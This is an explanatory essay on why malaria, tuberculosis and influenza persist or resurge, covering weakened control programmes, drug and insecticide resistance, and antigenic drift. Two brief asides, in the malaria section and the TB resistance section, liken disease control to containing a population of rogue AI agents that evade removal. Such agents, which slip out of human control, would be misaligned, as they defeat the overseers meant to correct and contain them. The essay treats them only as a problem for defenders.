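The 91% is the share of resurgences that reports linked to weakened control. It does not measure how often weakened programmes led to a resurgence, because a search for resurgences could not find the places where control lapsed and malaria did not return.

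The evidence on causes is also thin. Cohen and colleagues found 273 suggested causes in the literature, but only 45 came with an in-depth analysis. Of those, 27 concerned weakened programmes, so the better evidence at least supports the same conclusion. Several members of the team worked for an organisation that helps countries sustain malaria control, so they had some interest in the result. But many of the original reports may have come from people inside national programmes, who had reason to blame other causes.

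Malaria control sometimes weakened because it had succeeded. In Swaziland, officials stopped seeing malaria as a public health problem in the 1950s, and the programme shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In Thailand, foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970, after the share of blood samples with parasites had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share had risen to 8%. Cohen and colleagues call this an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, because a programme that works well makes its own funding harder to justify. Defenders who tolerated a small population of rogue AI agents could have the same trouble justifying spending on its control.

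*Resurgent and delayed malaria* points out, however, that a country can avoid resurgence if it greatly reduces transmission or improves access to treatment, and then sustains those gains.

### What is moving the level now

A steady control budget may not keep malaria steady, because the parasite and the mosquitoes evolve, which can make the same nets and drugs less effective.

The standard treatment combines an artemisinin drug with a partner drug. WHO lists four African countries (Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania) with confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, meaning the drug clears parasites from the blood more slowly. It suspects the same in four others. In some parts of Uganda, more than half of the parasites carry mutations associated with this resistance. The combinations still cure most infections, but they now depend more on the partner drugs, and only a few of those are in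 wide use.

Mosquitoes have also developed resistance to pyrethroids, the class of insecticide used in most bed nets. Of the 53 countries that reported on pyrethroid resistance between 2020 and 2024, 48 confirmed it. Manufacturers have responded by adding a second chemical to some nets. According to WHO's briefing on the report, these nets made up 84% of those shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, up from 10% in 2019.

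Some parasites have also become harder to detect. Many rapid tests look for a particular protein and can miss parasites that lack the gene for it. Forty-two countries have reported such parasites, and in six of them their share exceeds 15%.

The spread of a new mosquito in Africa could raise R0 itself. *Anopheles stephensi*, native to southern Asia and the Arabian Peninsula, appeared in Djibouti in 2012 and had reached nine African countries by 2024, when Niger first reported it. It thrives in cities, where malaria has usually been less common, and resists many of the insecticides that health workers use.

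Money is the most immediate concern. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. Total development aid fell by 21% from 2024 to 2025, and the cuts forced countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, so a rise in infections would be harder to notice. Peter Sands runs the Global Fund, a large funder of malaria programmes. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, he predicted more cases and deaths for 2025 and warned of a "massive resurgence".

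Two countries have since reported the opposite. *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the country's recorded cases fell by 32% and its malaria deaths by 44% between 2024 and 2025. In Malawi, cases fell from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (allAfrica, 2026). Two countries cannot settle the global question, and Malawi's malaria programme partly credits nets it handed out in 2024 and 2025, so the effect of reduced funding may come later. But WHO also found that countries had kept most net campaigns and seasonal drug programmes on track despite the cuts.

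Resistance does not make a rise in cases inevitable. Partial resistance to artemisinin first appeared in South-East Asia, yet cases of the deadliest kind of malaria in the countries along the Mekong fell by nearly 90% between 2015 and 2024. Governments there treated resistance as a reason to spend more and coordinate better. Even keeping malaria at a constant level requires adapting control measures as the parasite and the mosquitoes change.

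### Countries that reached zero mostly stayed there

History mostly contradicts the standard theory that a country that had eliminated malaria would have to keep spraying until the whole world was free of it. The reasoning was that malaria returns whenever control weakens, so reaching zero would not help much, because travellers would bring the parasite back and the mosquitoes would still be there.

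The global eradication programme began in 1955 and lost its funding in 1969, when some countries had already eliminated malaria and others were still on the way. Chiyaka, Tatem and colleagues (2013), in *The Stability of Malaria Elimination*, treat this as a natural experiment. Smith and colleagues compared what happened next:

| Outcome of the elimination programme | Countries | Countries with a later resurgence |
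|---|---|---|
| Reached zero | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Did not reach zero | 49 | 36 (73%) |

Infection Control Today's *Research Suggests Malaria Can Be Defeated Without a Globally Led Eradication Program* (2013) reports a similar result from a wider count. Of the 79 countries that eliminated malaria between 1945 and 2010, 75 stayed free of it. The two 2013 papers share most of their authors and draw on the same history, so their results are not independent confirmations.

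Malaria had chances to return to countries that had eliminated it. In records from 30 of these countries, Smith and colleagues counted 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 caught locally. They estimate that the potential for transmission in these countries had fallen at least fiftyfold since malaria was endemic.

"Zero" therefore means that chains of infection keep dying out. If each case leads to 0.25 further cases on average, 100 imported cases cause 25 local ones, those cause about six more, and the chains end after about 33 local cases in total. The United States had about 1,200 imported cases a year when *How absolute is zero?* appeared, and they occasionally led to a few local infections, such as three in Virginia in 2002.

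Why did transmission fall so far? Smith and colleagues consider several explanations, and more than one could be true.

Malaria may have been easier to control from the start in the countries that succeeded. They were richer on average (about $7,600 per person compared with $2,100), had three times as many doctors per head, and had less malaria in 1900. This is the most serious objection to reading the table as evidence that reaching zero protects a country. These advantages probably explain some of the difference, but 14 countries stayed free of malaria despite being poorer than South Korea, the poorest of the four countries where malaria came back after elimination.

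Travel patterns may also help, because imported cases mostly arrive in cities, where malaria spreads poorly, and seldom reach the remote areas where it would spread well. In some places the mix of mosquito species has changed. Spraying with DDT removed one important species from much of South Africa, although the species returned after the country switched to another insecticide.

The most interesting explanation is that people lose their clinical immunity once malaria has been absent for some years, so an infected person usually develops a fever around the tenth day and sees a doctor. In the deadliest kind of malaria, the parasite needs about 12 days before it can infect a mosquito, so prompt treatment can cut an infectious period of months to a few days. The parasite then needs about two more weeks to develop inside a mosquito, which gives health workers time to look for other cases.

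Smith and colleagues found in a simple model of this that the same place, with the same mosquitoes and clinics, can have two stable states. If malaria is common, most infected adults feel well, few get treatment, and malaria stays common. If it has been absent for long enough, nearly everyone who catches it falls ill and gets treatment, and it stays absent. An unstable level of infection separates the two states. Above it, infections grow until malaria is endemic again, and below it, they die out.

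This happens only when R0 is in a middle range. Where R0 is low, treatment alone can eliminate malaria. Where R0 is very high, malaria comes back unless mosquito control continues indefinitely, no matter how long the country has been free of it.

In the middle range, the outcome depends heavily on when a country relaxes control. If it pushes malaria to a low level and then stops spraying, many people still have clinical immunity, so infections spread unnoticed and the old level returns. If it keeps spraying for several more years, until that immunity has faded, it may be able to stop most mosquito control and rely on ordinary clinics and a quick response to outbreaks. Sri Lanka stopped spraying a year after its lowest count, which may have been too soon, although nobody knows how quickly clinical immunity fades.

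On this account, holding malaria at a low level can cost more in the long run than eliminating it. The country has to keep paying for control and remains vulnerable to budget cuts, whereas elimination removes the local reservoir of infection and makes the remaining work easier. Smith and colleagues do not claim this holds everywhere, because their model is deliberately simple and few countries with the very high transmission found in tropical Africa have tested the idea.

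Eliminating malaria also carries a risk. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* warns that if the disease returns after immunity has faded, it may cause more illness than before, because adults are no longer protected.

The result may not carry over to other diseases either. Immunity keeps measles out of a country, so the country has to keep vaccinating after it reaches zero cases. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports that 11 countries previously declared free of measles had large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025.

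## Tuberculosis: a long decline that reversed, with drug-resistant strains

Malaria can return within a few years when control weakens. Tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial disease that mostly attacks the lungs and spreads through the air, responds more slowly, which makes neglect harder to notice. In the United States, TB cases kept falling for decades while governments cut the programmes that controlled the disease. Cases then rose, and by 1991 nearly a fifth of TB samples in New York City were resistant to both of the main drugs.

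Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent. WHO estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died, according to CIDRAP's *WHO: Funding cuts threaten global progress against TB*. That is roughly one death for every nine cases, compared with one for every 460 cases of malaria.

The global rate of TB is also steady. New cases fell from 131 per 100,000 people in 2024 to 129 in 2025, and by only 14% over the decade from 2015 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). Deaths fell faster, by 35%. Regional trends differed widely. Over the same decade, the rate of new cases fell by 42% in Europe and 30% in Africa but rose by 13% in the Americas, where 2025 was the fifth year of increase in a row (Europa Press, *Los países aumentan un 14% la financiación nacional contra la tuberculosis*).

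About 370,000 people developed TB that resists rifampicin, one of the two main drugs, and only 42% of them received treatment, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026).

### Latent infection

Most people who inhale TB bacteria do not fall ill. Their immune systems keep the bacteria in check but may not kill them all. This latent infection causes no symptoms and does not spread to other people, but the bacteria can start multiplying again years later, especially if age or another illness weakens the person's immunity. WHO's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2018* estimated that about 1.7 billion people, or 23% of the world's population, had latent TB. That is about 160 times the number who now fall ill each year.

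A country's case count does not include these people. If a health service stopped all transmission tomorrow, TB cases would keep appearing for decades from infections caught long before.

William Stead, who later ran the TB programme in Arkansas, learned partly from his own family that a TB infection can cause disease decades later. He tells the story in *TB Control at the Millennium*, a collection CDC published in 2000. Stead's grandfather died of TB in 1890, when Stead's father was 15. The father died at 83, and the autopsy found active TB in a lung and a kidney. Doctors then believed that TB in adults came from a new infection. Stead concluded that his father's old infection had become active again, because an X-ray three years earlier had shown old scars and the nursing facility screened all its patients every year. The infection had probably not been dormant the whole time, since the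 family remembered several suspicious illnesses, and a young grandson who lived with him had developed what looked like TB. Stead then went through old X-rays at a Milwaukee sanatorium and found earlier scars in a fairly large share of patients with active disease.

Stead's later work suggests that the reservoir also shrinks. He expected most people entering Arkansas nursing homes to test positive for past infection, because they had grown up when TB was common, but only 15–20% did. He concluded that healthy old people often outlive their TB bacteria. If that is true elsewhere, the 1.7 billion probably includes many people who no longer carry live bacteria. Those people could catch TB again, however. In one nursing home outbreak, 60 people went from testing negative to testing positive, and ten of them had active TB.

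Case counts also miss some active disease. A national survey in India found that nearly half of people with TB had no symptoms, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026). Worldwide, about 2.2 million of the people who developed TB in 2025 were never diagnosed or never officially recorded.

### The American decline and its reversal

The United States recorded 84,304 cases of TB in 1953 and 22,201 in 1985. Cases had been falling by about 5% a year, helped by the first effective drugs. Federal, state and local agencies all reduced their spending on TB control between 1953 and 1979. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* (Cole, Nilsen et al., 2020) attributes the cuts to a widespread perception that TB had become much less common.

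The decline stopped in the mid-1980s. Cole and colleagues describe a plateau from 1984 to 1988, followed by a 14% rise in the rate of new cases from 1989 to 1992. In 1992 the country recorded about a fifth more cases than in 1985. If cases had kept falling by 5% a year, there would have been about 15,500 in 1992, so the actual number was roughly 70% above the old trend.

TB cases fell for nearly three decades up to 1980 while budgets shrank, but some of that fall probably reflected much earlier success. Each generation had grown up with less TB around it and carried less latent infection into old age, so cases would have kept falling for a while even under a weak programme. The decline therefore didn't show that the cuts were harmless. The long delay between the cuts and the later rise in cases also makes it harder to prove that one caused the other, because much else had changed by then.

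### New York City

New York City recorded its lowest number of TB cases in 1978. By 1992 the number had nearly tripled, to 3,811, or 52 per 100,000 people, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*.

Paula Fujiwara and Thomas Frieden, who both directed the city's TB programme, blame a fiscal crisis and a change in federal funding for dismantling the earlier system. Staff started treating the patients they could find, but lost track of many because new infectious cases kept arriving. Fewer than half of the city's patients finished treatment, and in Central Harlem only 11% did. Experts repeatedly warned the city but got no more money. When Fujiwara and Frieden asked one long-serving employee how it had felt to see cases increase year after year, the employee said, "We thought that's just the way it was."

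Homelessness made TB easier to catch and harder to treat. In the 1970s and 1980s, about 6–7% of New York's homeless people had active TB, and by 1992 homeless people accounted for up to a quarter of the city's cases (Hayward and Coker, 2000, *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London as it did in New York?*). The same paper describes a genetic study of bacteria from 344 New York patients in April 1991. In that study, 37% of all patients and 49% of homeless patients carried a strain that matched another patient's, which suggests recent spread rather than an old infection becoming active.

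Two events in 1991 finally got the city's attention. Drug-resistant TB broke out in several hospitals, and Frieden ran a month-long citywide survey of resistance after a doctor, Karen Brudney, reported that she thought it was increasing. In 19% of the samples, the bacteria were multidrug-resistant, meaning they resisted both isoniazid and rifampicin, the two main drugs. In 1984 the city's figure had been about 3%.

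Half of the patients in the survey had taken TB drugs before, and a third of those had multidrug-resistant TB. That implies a rate of only about 5% among patients who had never taken the drugs. Frieden and colleagues (1993) found that previous treatment was the strongest predictor of drug resistance. They also found that, among patients with AIDS, 80% of those with resistant bacteria died during the follow-up period, compared with 47% of the others.

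In 1992 Frieden took over the city's programme and made directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose, the standard treatment. Clinics opened in the evenings and on Saturdays, hospitals and jails improved infection control, and the director personally reviewed each of the city's thousands of cases. Some patients with both TB and HIV received the equivalent of $100 a month for keeping up their treatment. As a last resort, the city could detain people who refused treatment.

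The recovery took a lot of money and labour. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995), the follow-up study by Frieden's team, reports that between 1992 and 1994 the number of patients in directly observed therapy rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300, and health workers provided more than 32,000 patient-months of observation. Cases fell by 21% over those two years. Multidrug-resistant cases fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998, and by 2008 the city had only 895 TB cases of any kind.

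However, cases increased among elderly people and people born abroad, whose disease more often came from infections they had caught many years earlier. Observed therapy can stop TB from spreading, but people who are already infected can still fall ill unless they take preventive treatment. New York later tried to provide this treatment, which Fujiwara and Frieden found harder in many ways than treating the sick, because people who feel well are reluctant to take medicine.

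### How unfinished treatment produces resistance

TB bacteria become resistant through chance mutations, which occur with or without drugs. Doctors prescribe several drugs at once because a bacterium is unlikely to resist all of them. Suppose, in round numbers, that a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which one in a million resists isoniazid and one in a hundred million resists rifampicin. About 1,000 bacteria would survive isoniazid alone, and about ten would survive rifampicin alone. But if the two resistances arise independently, only about one patient in 100,000 would carry a bacterium that resists both. Taken together for the several months required, the two drugs should therefore cure almost everyone.

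Now suppose the patient takes the pills irregularly, and for some weeks only isoniazid is working. It kills nearly all the bacteria, so the patient feels better and stops treatment. The 1,000 resistant bacteria survive and multiply until there are a billion again, nearly all of them resistant to isoniazid. By chance, about ten of these also resist rifampicin. When the patient falls ill again and a clinic prescribes the same two drugs, only rifampicin works. It kills all the bacteria except those ten, which can grow into an infection that neither drug will cure.

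The drugs did not cause the mutations. They killed the competing bacteria and left the mutants to multiply. (Defenders who only partly suppress rogue AI agents might similarly leave behind the ones that are hardest to remove.)

The patient can then pass the resistant bacteria to people who have never missed a pill. Sullivan, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Emergence of fluoroquinolone-resistant tuberculosis in New York City*, traced both routes for resistance to another class of drugs, the fluoroquinolones. Of the 22 patients they identified between 1991 and 1993, resistance had developed in 16 because of inadequate or inappropriate treatment. The other six had caught bacteria that were already resistant, five of them in hospital.

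A badly run treatment programme can therefore create a problem that no treatment at all would not. Untreated TB kills many people, but it gives resistant bacteria no particular advantage. *Drug resistance reversal*, a review of places that reduced resistance, points out that the usual remedy is to use fewer drugs, whereas New York's was partly to use more, by making sure that patients finished their treatment.

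The TB that returned was also harder to cure than the TB the city had neglected. The older treatment for drug-resistant TB lasted up to two years and included painful injections and toxic drugs. A newer treatment takes six months and uses only pills, but in 2025 just 42% of patients treated for drug-resistant TB received it.

Resistance does not always keep growing, though. New York nearly eliminated its multidrug-resistant cases within six years. Worldwide, the share of new TB patients with strains resistant to rifampicin, or to both main drugs, fell from an estimated 4.7% in 2015 to 3.2% in 2024, according to ContagionLive (2025), although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

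### How much of the rise was due to HIV

HIV is the main alternative explanation for the American resurgence. The virus destroys immune cells that control latent TB, so an infection that might have stayed latent for life can become active, and a new infection can cause disease much sooner. HIV spread through New York in the same years that TB cases rose. If it caused the whole increase, the resurgence would be weak evidence about the effects of weakened control.

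TB cases in New York began rising after 1978, three years before doctors first described AIDS, which suggests that HIV was not the only cause. Brudney and Dobkin studied 224 consecutive TB patients at a large public hospital in 1988. In *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (1991), they argued that homelessness, worsening poverty and events before the AIDS epidemic had all contributed significantly. A later study, *Neighborhood poverty and the resurgence of tuberculosis in New York City, 1984-1992*, found a strong association between a neighbourhood's poverty and its rate of TB.

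The recovery is better evidence. Between 1992 and 1994, TB cases fell by more than 20% among New Yorkers known to have HIV, before effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in the mid-1990s. Deaths from AIDS may explain some of this fall, but the city had also greatly improved its TB treatment, and Frieden's team thought this was the main reason. Mississippi is a weaker comparison because it had a much smaller HIV epidemic than New York. It introduced observed therapy across the state in the mid-1980s, and its new cases began to fall while the national decline was stalling.

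HIV may also have contributed to drug resistance. Relias Media's *Epidemics of HIV and Tuberculosis Foster Drug-Resistance* describes a San Francisco study suggesting that resistance could develop even when doctors followed good medical practice. So unfinished treatment probably does not explain every resistant case in New York.

Cole and colleagues list HIV, immigration from countries with more TB, poor infection control and funding cuts as causes of the national rise. *Tuberculosis in the AIDS era* (Sepkowitz, Raffalli and colleagues, 1995) gives a similar list, but nobody seems to have shown convincingly how much each cause contributed. HIV probably explains much of the rise's size and speed, while the weakened programme explains why so many patients went without proper treatment and why the city took so long to respond. Each also made the other's effects worse, because HIV increased the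 number of TB patients just as clinics were losing track of the ones they had. A programme that could barely control TB in 1978 might well have failed ten years later even without further cuts, because the population it served had become much more vulnerable.

### The setback from COVID-19 and the cuts in aid

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a smaller reversal worldwide. Health services diverted staff and money, and the number of people with TB who went undiagnosed or unreported rose to around 4 million a year in 2020 and 2021, according to MLO's *Tuberculosis resurges as top infectious disease killer*. WHO's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2023* (2023) estimated that the rate of new cases rose by 3.9% between 2020 and 2022, after years of decline. The rate began to fall again in 2024, by about 2%, and fell by another 1.6% in 2025.

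That second fall came despite large cuts in foreign aid. International funding for TB dropped from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $0.94 billion in 2025, and the United States ended 79% of the TB-related awards from its aid agency, USAID. But affected countries raised their own spending from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, so total funding increased. Of the 23 countries most exposed to changes in foreign aid, 13 spent more on TB than the year before. Total funding still fell in some countries with a lot of TB. Katherine Floyd, who leads WHO's TB monitoring, said the data showed no clear-cut effect of the cuts so far, according to CIDRAP.

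Modelling studies cited in ContagionLive's *WHO Marks Progress Against TB in Face of Funding Cuts* suggest that continued cuts could cause up to 2 million more deaths and 10 million more cases between 2025 and 2035. Spread evenly, the extra deaths would add about a sixth to the current yearly toll. These upper estimates assume that the cuts last, but in the first year of data governments were replacing the lost money. WHO warns that the effects may still take time to appear (UA.News' *Global tuberculosis incidence fell by 1.6% in 2025*), and US history supports that warning, because cases there fell for about thirty years while funding shrank. One good year after a cut is therefore only weak reassurance.

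## Influenza: a yearly return of a virus that keeps changing

Malaria and tuberculosis came back where people neglected control measures, but influenza can cause a bad winter even when control is as good as the year before, because the virus changes.

In broad outline, influenza looks like one of the steadiest endemic diseases. It returns to temperate countries every winter, and Sánchez chose it as his model of an illness that a country can live with. The estimates in CDC's *Past Seasons Estimated Influenza Disease Burden* average about 36,000 American deaths a season for the five seasons from 2010–11 and about 33,000 for the next five.

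People who recover from influenza have antibodies against the virus that infected them. If the virus never changed, this immunity would keep later epidemics much smaller. Influenza can keep causing large epidemics mainly because each winter's viruses differ a little from the ones people have already been exposed to.

### Drift and shift

Two types of influenza virus, A and B, cause the winter epidemics. Influenza A viruses have names such as H3N2 and H1N1, after the versions of two surface proteins they carry. The H stands for haemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to a person's cells. Antibodies that bind to haemagglutinin can block this attachment, so protection against infection depends heavily on how well a person's antibodies fit the protein.

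Antigenic drift is the gradual change in influenza's surface proteins that lets the virus infect people who are immune to earlier versions. It begins with the many errors the virus makes when it copies its genes. Most of these errors harm the virus or make no difference, but a few change the surface protein haemagglutinin at a spot where antibodies attach, so antibodies from earlier infections bind less well. As with SARS-CoV-2, such a mutation becomes an advantage once many people are immune, because the mutant can infect some people whom other variants cannot.

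A small advantage of this kind is enough. Suppose R0 is 2 and half the population is immune, so each case causes one new case and infections hold steady. A new variant that can infect one in five of the immune people can infect 60% of the population instead of 50%, so each case causes 1.2 new ones. If a case takes three days to cause the next, the new variant's infections would multiply about 240-fold in three months, unless immunity to it built up first.

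Suppose also that people who catch the new variant become immune to both. Fewer than half of the population is then susceptible to the old variant, so each of its cases causes less than one new case on average, and it dies out. The new variant has replaced it, and the process can start again.

Antigenic shift is a much larger and rarer change. It happens when a virus with a haemagglutinin that few people have encountered starts to spread between humans. The virus usually comes from an animal or forms when human and animal viruses exchange genes. Because hardly anyone is immune, it can cause a pandemic, as H3N2 did in 1968 and an H1N1 virus from pigs did in 2009.

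Shift can also replace a virus with a different one that has the same name. *Antigenic Patterns and Evolution of the Human Influenza A (H1N1) Virus* separates the H1N1 viruses found in people into two very different lineages. One infected people from 1918 to 1957 and again from 1977 to 2008. The other came from pigs and caused the 2009 pandemic. H1N1 was endemic in 2008 and is endemic now, but today's viruses do not descend from those infecting people in 2008.

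### Why the change comes in jumps

Researchers measure drift by comparing how well the same antibodies work against two strains, usually in a test that uses red blood cells. Haemagglutinin makes these cells clump together, and antibodies that bind to it prevent the clumping. A technician takes serum from a ferret that has had one strain of influenza and dilutes it in twofold steps until it no longer prevents clumping. If the serum works against that strain at dilutions up to 1 in 1,280, but against a second strain only up to 1 in 160, the two strains are eightfold apart, or three twofold steps.

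In *Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus* (2004), Derek Smith, Alan Lapedes and colleagues combined many such measurements for H3N2 viruses from 1968 to 2003. They placed the viruses on a two-dimensional map whose distances matched the measured differences as closely as possible. The viruses fell into 11 clusters, each named after a place and year, from Hong Kong 1968 to Fujian 2002. A new cluster appeared about every three years on average.

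The viruses' genes changed fairly continuously over those 35 years, but their position on the antigenic map stayed in roughly the same area for some years and then jumped. This happened because a few genetic changes had a disproportionately large effect on what antibodies could recognise.

The number of clusters depends partly on the method. *PREDAC-CNN*, which predicts clusters from gene sequences, finds 14 for H3N2 between 1968 and 2023. *A sequence-based machine learning model for predicting antigenic distance* finds 10 up to 2003 and another 11 by 2022. *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution* found substantially less drift in H1N1 and influenza B than in H3N2.

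In 2006, Koelle and colleagues proposed a model called epochal evolution to explain the jumps. The same antibodies recognise many different versions of haemagglutinin, so a virus can mutate from one to another without spreading much better or worse. But the effect of a mutation depends on the mutations that came before it. For example, a virus might escape existing antibodies only if it has both mutation A and mutation B. A lineage that acquires only A still can't escape. If a descendant acquires B some years later, that equally small genetic change suddenly lets it infect millions of people who had been immune.

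Gene sequences support part of this account. *Long intervals of stasis punctuated by bursts of positive selection* examined H3N2 from 1994 to 2005 and found long periods in which mutations in haemagglutinin were no more common where antibodies attach than elsewhere. New strains replaced old ones slowly in those periods, which suggests the mutations gave them little advantage.

The model is probably incomplete, however. When *Phylodynamic Inference and Model Assessment with Approximate Bayesian Computation* fitted a version of it to Dutch case data and gene sequences from northern Europe, the simulated virus split into more coexisting lineages than the real one. Real H3N2 has a single main line of descent, and *Canalization of the evolutionary trajectory of the human influenza virus* reports that side branches last only one to five years. *The Roles of Competition and Mutation in Shaping Antigenic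 and Genetic Diversity* (Zinder, Bedford and colleagues, 2013) describes two rival explanations for this pattern. New variants with the potential to succeed may be rare, or they may arise all the time but mostly fail because people already have immunity to something similar.

If Koelle and colleagues are even roughly right, a few years without antigenic change are poor evidence that the virus has become stable. It may be accumulating mutations that have no antigenic effect until one more occurs.

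### How much seasons differ

The average of about 34,000 American deaths a season hides a wide spread:

| US season | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 130,000 | 12,000 |
| 2014–15 | 590,000 | 51,000 |
| 2017–18 | 710,000 | 51,000 |
| 2020–21 | Too little influenza to estimate | Too little influenza to estimate |
| 2021–22 | 100,000 | 4,900 |
| 2024–25 | 710,000 | 45,000 |

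The figures for 2024–25 come from CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary*, and the rest come from CDC's 2024 table for past seasons. CDC has since slightly revised some of the figures in that table. All the figures are uncertain because CDC estimates them with a model based on hospital admissions in areas with about a tenth of the population. The range for deaths in 2017–18 is wide, from 36,000 to 95,000, but it does not overlap with the range for 2021–22, from 4,000 to 24,000.

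COVID-19 restrictions probably explain why 2021–22 was so mild. Even without the pandemic years, the worst seasons had about four times as many deaths as 2011–12.

A sick person's risk of dying also varied. Influenza made an estimated 21 million people ill in 2010–11 and killed 36,000, while in 2019–20 it made an estimated 35 million ill but killed only 25,000. Much of this difference may come from which age groups caught influenza, since people aged 65 or over accounted for 71% of the deaths in 2024–25.

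Influenza's recovery after the COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence for a stable equilibrium. Activity in 2020–21 was the lowest since CDC began its current reporting in 1997. By 2022–23 the virus was again causing about 31 million illnesses, a typical number, and 2024–25 was the first high-severity season since 2017–18. However, Yamagata, one of the two lineages of influenza B, never came back. All 4,093 influenza B viruses that American public health laboratories assigned to a lineage in 2025–26 belonged to the other lineage, Victoria.

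Drift explains only some of the variation between seasons. *Antigenic drift and subtype interference shape A(H3N2) epidemic dynamics* compared regional epidemics in the United States from 1997 to 2019. When H3N2 had changed more since the previous season, its epidemics tended to be larger and to affect more adults. But the amount of H1N1 circulating mattered more than how much H3N2 had changed, presumably because catching one gives people some protection against the other.

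### The 2025–26 season and subclade K

Influenza vaccines take months to make, so health authorities must choose the strains well before winter. WHO recommends strains each February for the northern hemisphere and each September for the southern, according to its *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026).

In 2025 a new form of H3N2, which researchers called subclade K, appeared after the strains for the northern hemisphere's vaccine had been chosen. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reports that CDC first identified it in June, although CDC's *Circulation of Drifted Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses Compared and Clinical Implications* (2025) gives August. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports that it had at least seven mutations in haemagglutinin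 beyond those that defined its parent group. By the end of the American season it made up 93% of the H3N2 viruses whose genes CDC had examined.

In laboratory tests, serum from ferrets infected with the vaccine's H3N2 strain recognised only 6 of 457 American H3N2 viruses well, according to the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026).

The vaccine nevertheless gave people some protection. To estimate how much, Maloney and colleagues studied patients who had sought care for a respiratory illness. They compared those who tested positive for influenza with those who tested negative. If the vaccine works, a smaller share of the positive patients should have had it. In the largest group, adults treated outside hospital wards, 26% of the positive patients and 35% of the negative ones were vaccinated. The odds of vaccination were therefore about 35% lower among the positive patients.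 Adjusting for age, place and date changed this to 34%, which is the vaccine's estimated effectiveness in this group.

Across their three networks, Maloney and colleagues estimated that the influenza vaccine was 41% effective against hospital admission for children and 30% for adults. Against outpatient visits, it was 38–41% effective for children and 22–34% for adults. These figures are lower than those from recent American seasons. At 34% effectiveness, about two thirds of the illness the vaccine might have prevented still occurs.

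*Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* found that vaccines were 25–45% effective across all ages in Europe, similar to other seasons. In Beijing, *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* put effectiveness at 23.5%. The early English estimates for children were much higher, at 72–75%, but they covered only the first weeks after vaccination, when protection is likely to be strongest.

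The ferret results may overstate the problem because each ferret had been exposed to only one strain of influenza. Most people have been exposed to several through infection or vaccination, and some of the resulting antibodies may also bind to a new variant. In *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season*, vaccinated people's antibody levels against subclade K were only 1.6 times lower than against the vaccine strain. CDC classifies a virus as drifted when the difference in ferret serum is more than fourfold in one test or at least eightfold in another.

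CDC estimates that the season caused at least 32 million illnesses, 390,000 hospital admissions and 24,000 deaths, and rates it as moderately severe overall but highly severe for children. At a conference in May, CDC's Alicia Budd said its peak, burden and severity were "within historic norms overall" (Budd, 2026, *Influenza Activity in the United States*). This is fair evidence for the view that endemic diseases stay within a familiar range. The virus had drifted far from the vaccine, but the population had a lot of immunity from earlier years, and the winter was bad without setting a record.

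The figure of 390,000 admissions is the bottom of a range, though news reports often compare it with the central estimates for earlier seasons. *How flu admissions compare to past seasons* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) gives the full range as 390,000 to 800,000, and the top would exceed every season since 2010–11. The cumulative rate of hospital admissions was the third highest in that period, after 2017–18 and 2024–25, and the rate for children aged 5 to 17 was the highest. In September, CDC had still not published its final summary of the season, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026).

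### The 2026–27 season so far

Officials changed all three strains in the American flu vaccine for 2026–27, and CDC's *2026-2027 Flu Season* (2026) lists a subclade K virus as the new H3N2 component. H3N2 then became rare. Infobae's *La gripe se dispara en EEUU antes del invierno* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the influenza A viruses that American laboratories had subtyped by 21 November 2026 were H1N1.

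The season also started unusually early. By the same date, CDC had recorded 15.8 hospital admissions per 100,000 people in the areas it monitors, the highest for that week since 2010–11. The Standard's *US flu cases climb to 4.6 million with 3,400 deaths reported* (2026) gives CDC estimates of at least 4.6 million illnesses, 61,000 admissions and 3,400 deaths so far. An early start does not mean the whole winter will be severe, and CDC's preliminary severity rating was still low for every age group.

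Many of the H1N1 viruses have a new haemagglutinin mutation called G155E. Ferret serum recognised 82 of 88 H1N1 viruses well, but WHO cited studies in which human antibodies responded less strongly to some viruses with the mutation (IBTimes UK's *Early US Flu Season Surges as Mutated H1N1 Raises Vaccine Concerns*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how well the vaccine works in practice, or whether G155E caused the early start to the US flu season.

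Another possibility is that H3N2's dominance in 2025–26 left people with less recent immunity to H1N1. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, suggested this "immunological gap" in The Straits Times' *Early US flu season, current strain may signal risk for younger people* (2026). If she is right, one subtype's dominance in a season makes it easier for the other to spread in the next, and influenza returns each year partly because different viruses alternate.

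### What persists, and what has to be renewed

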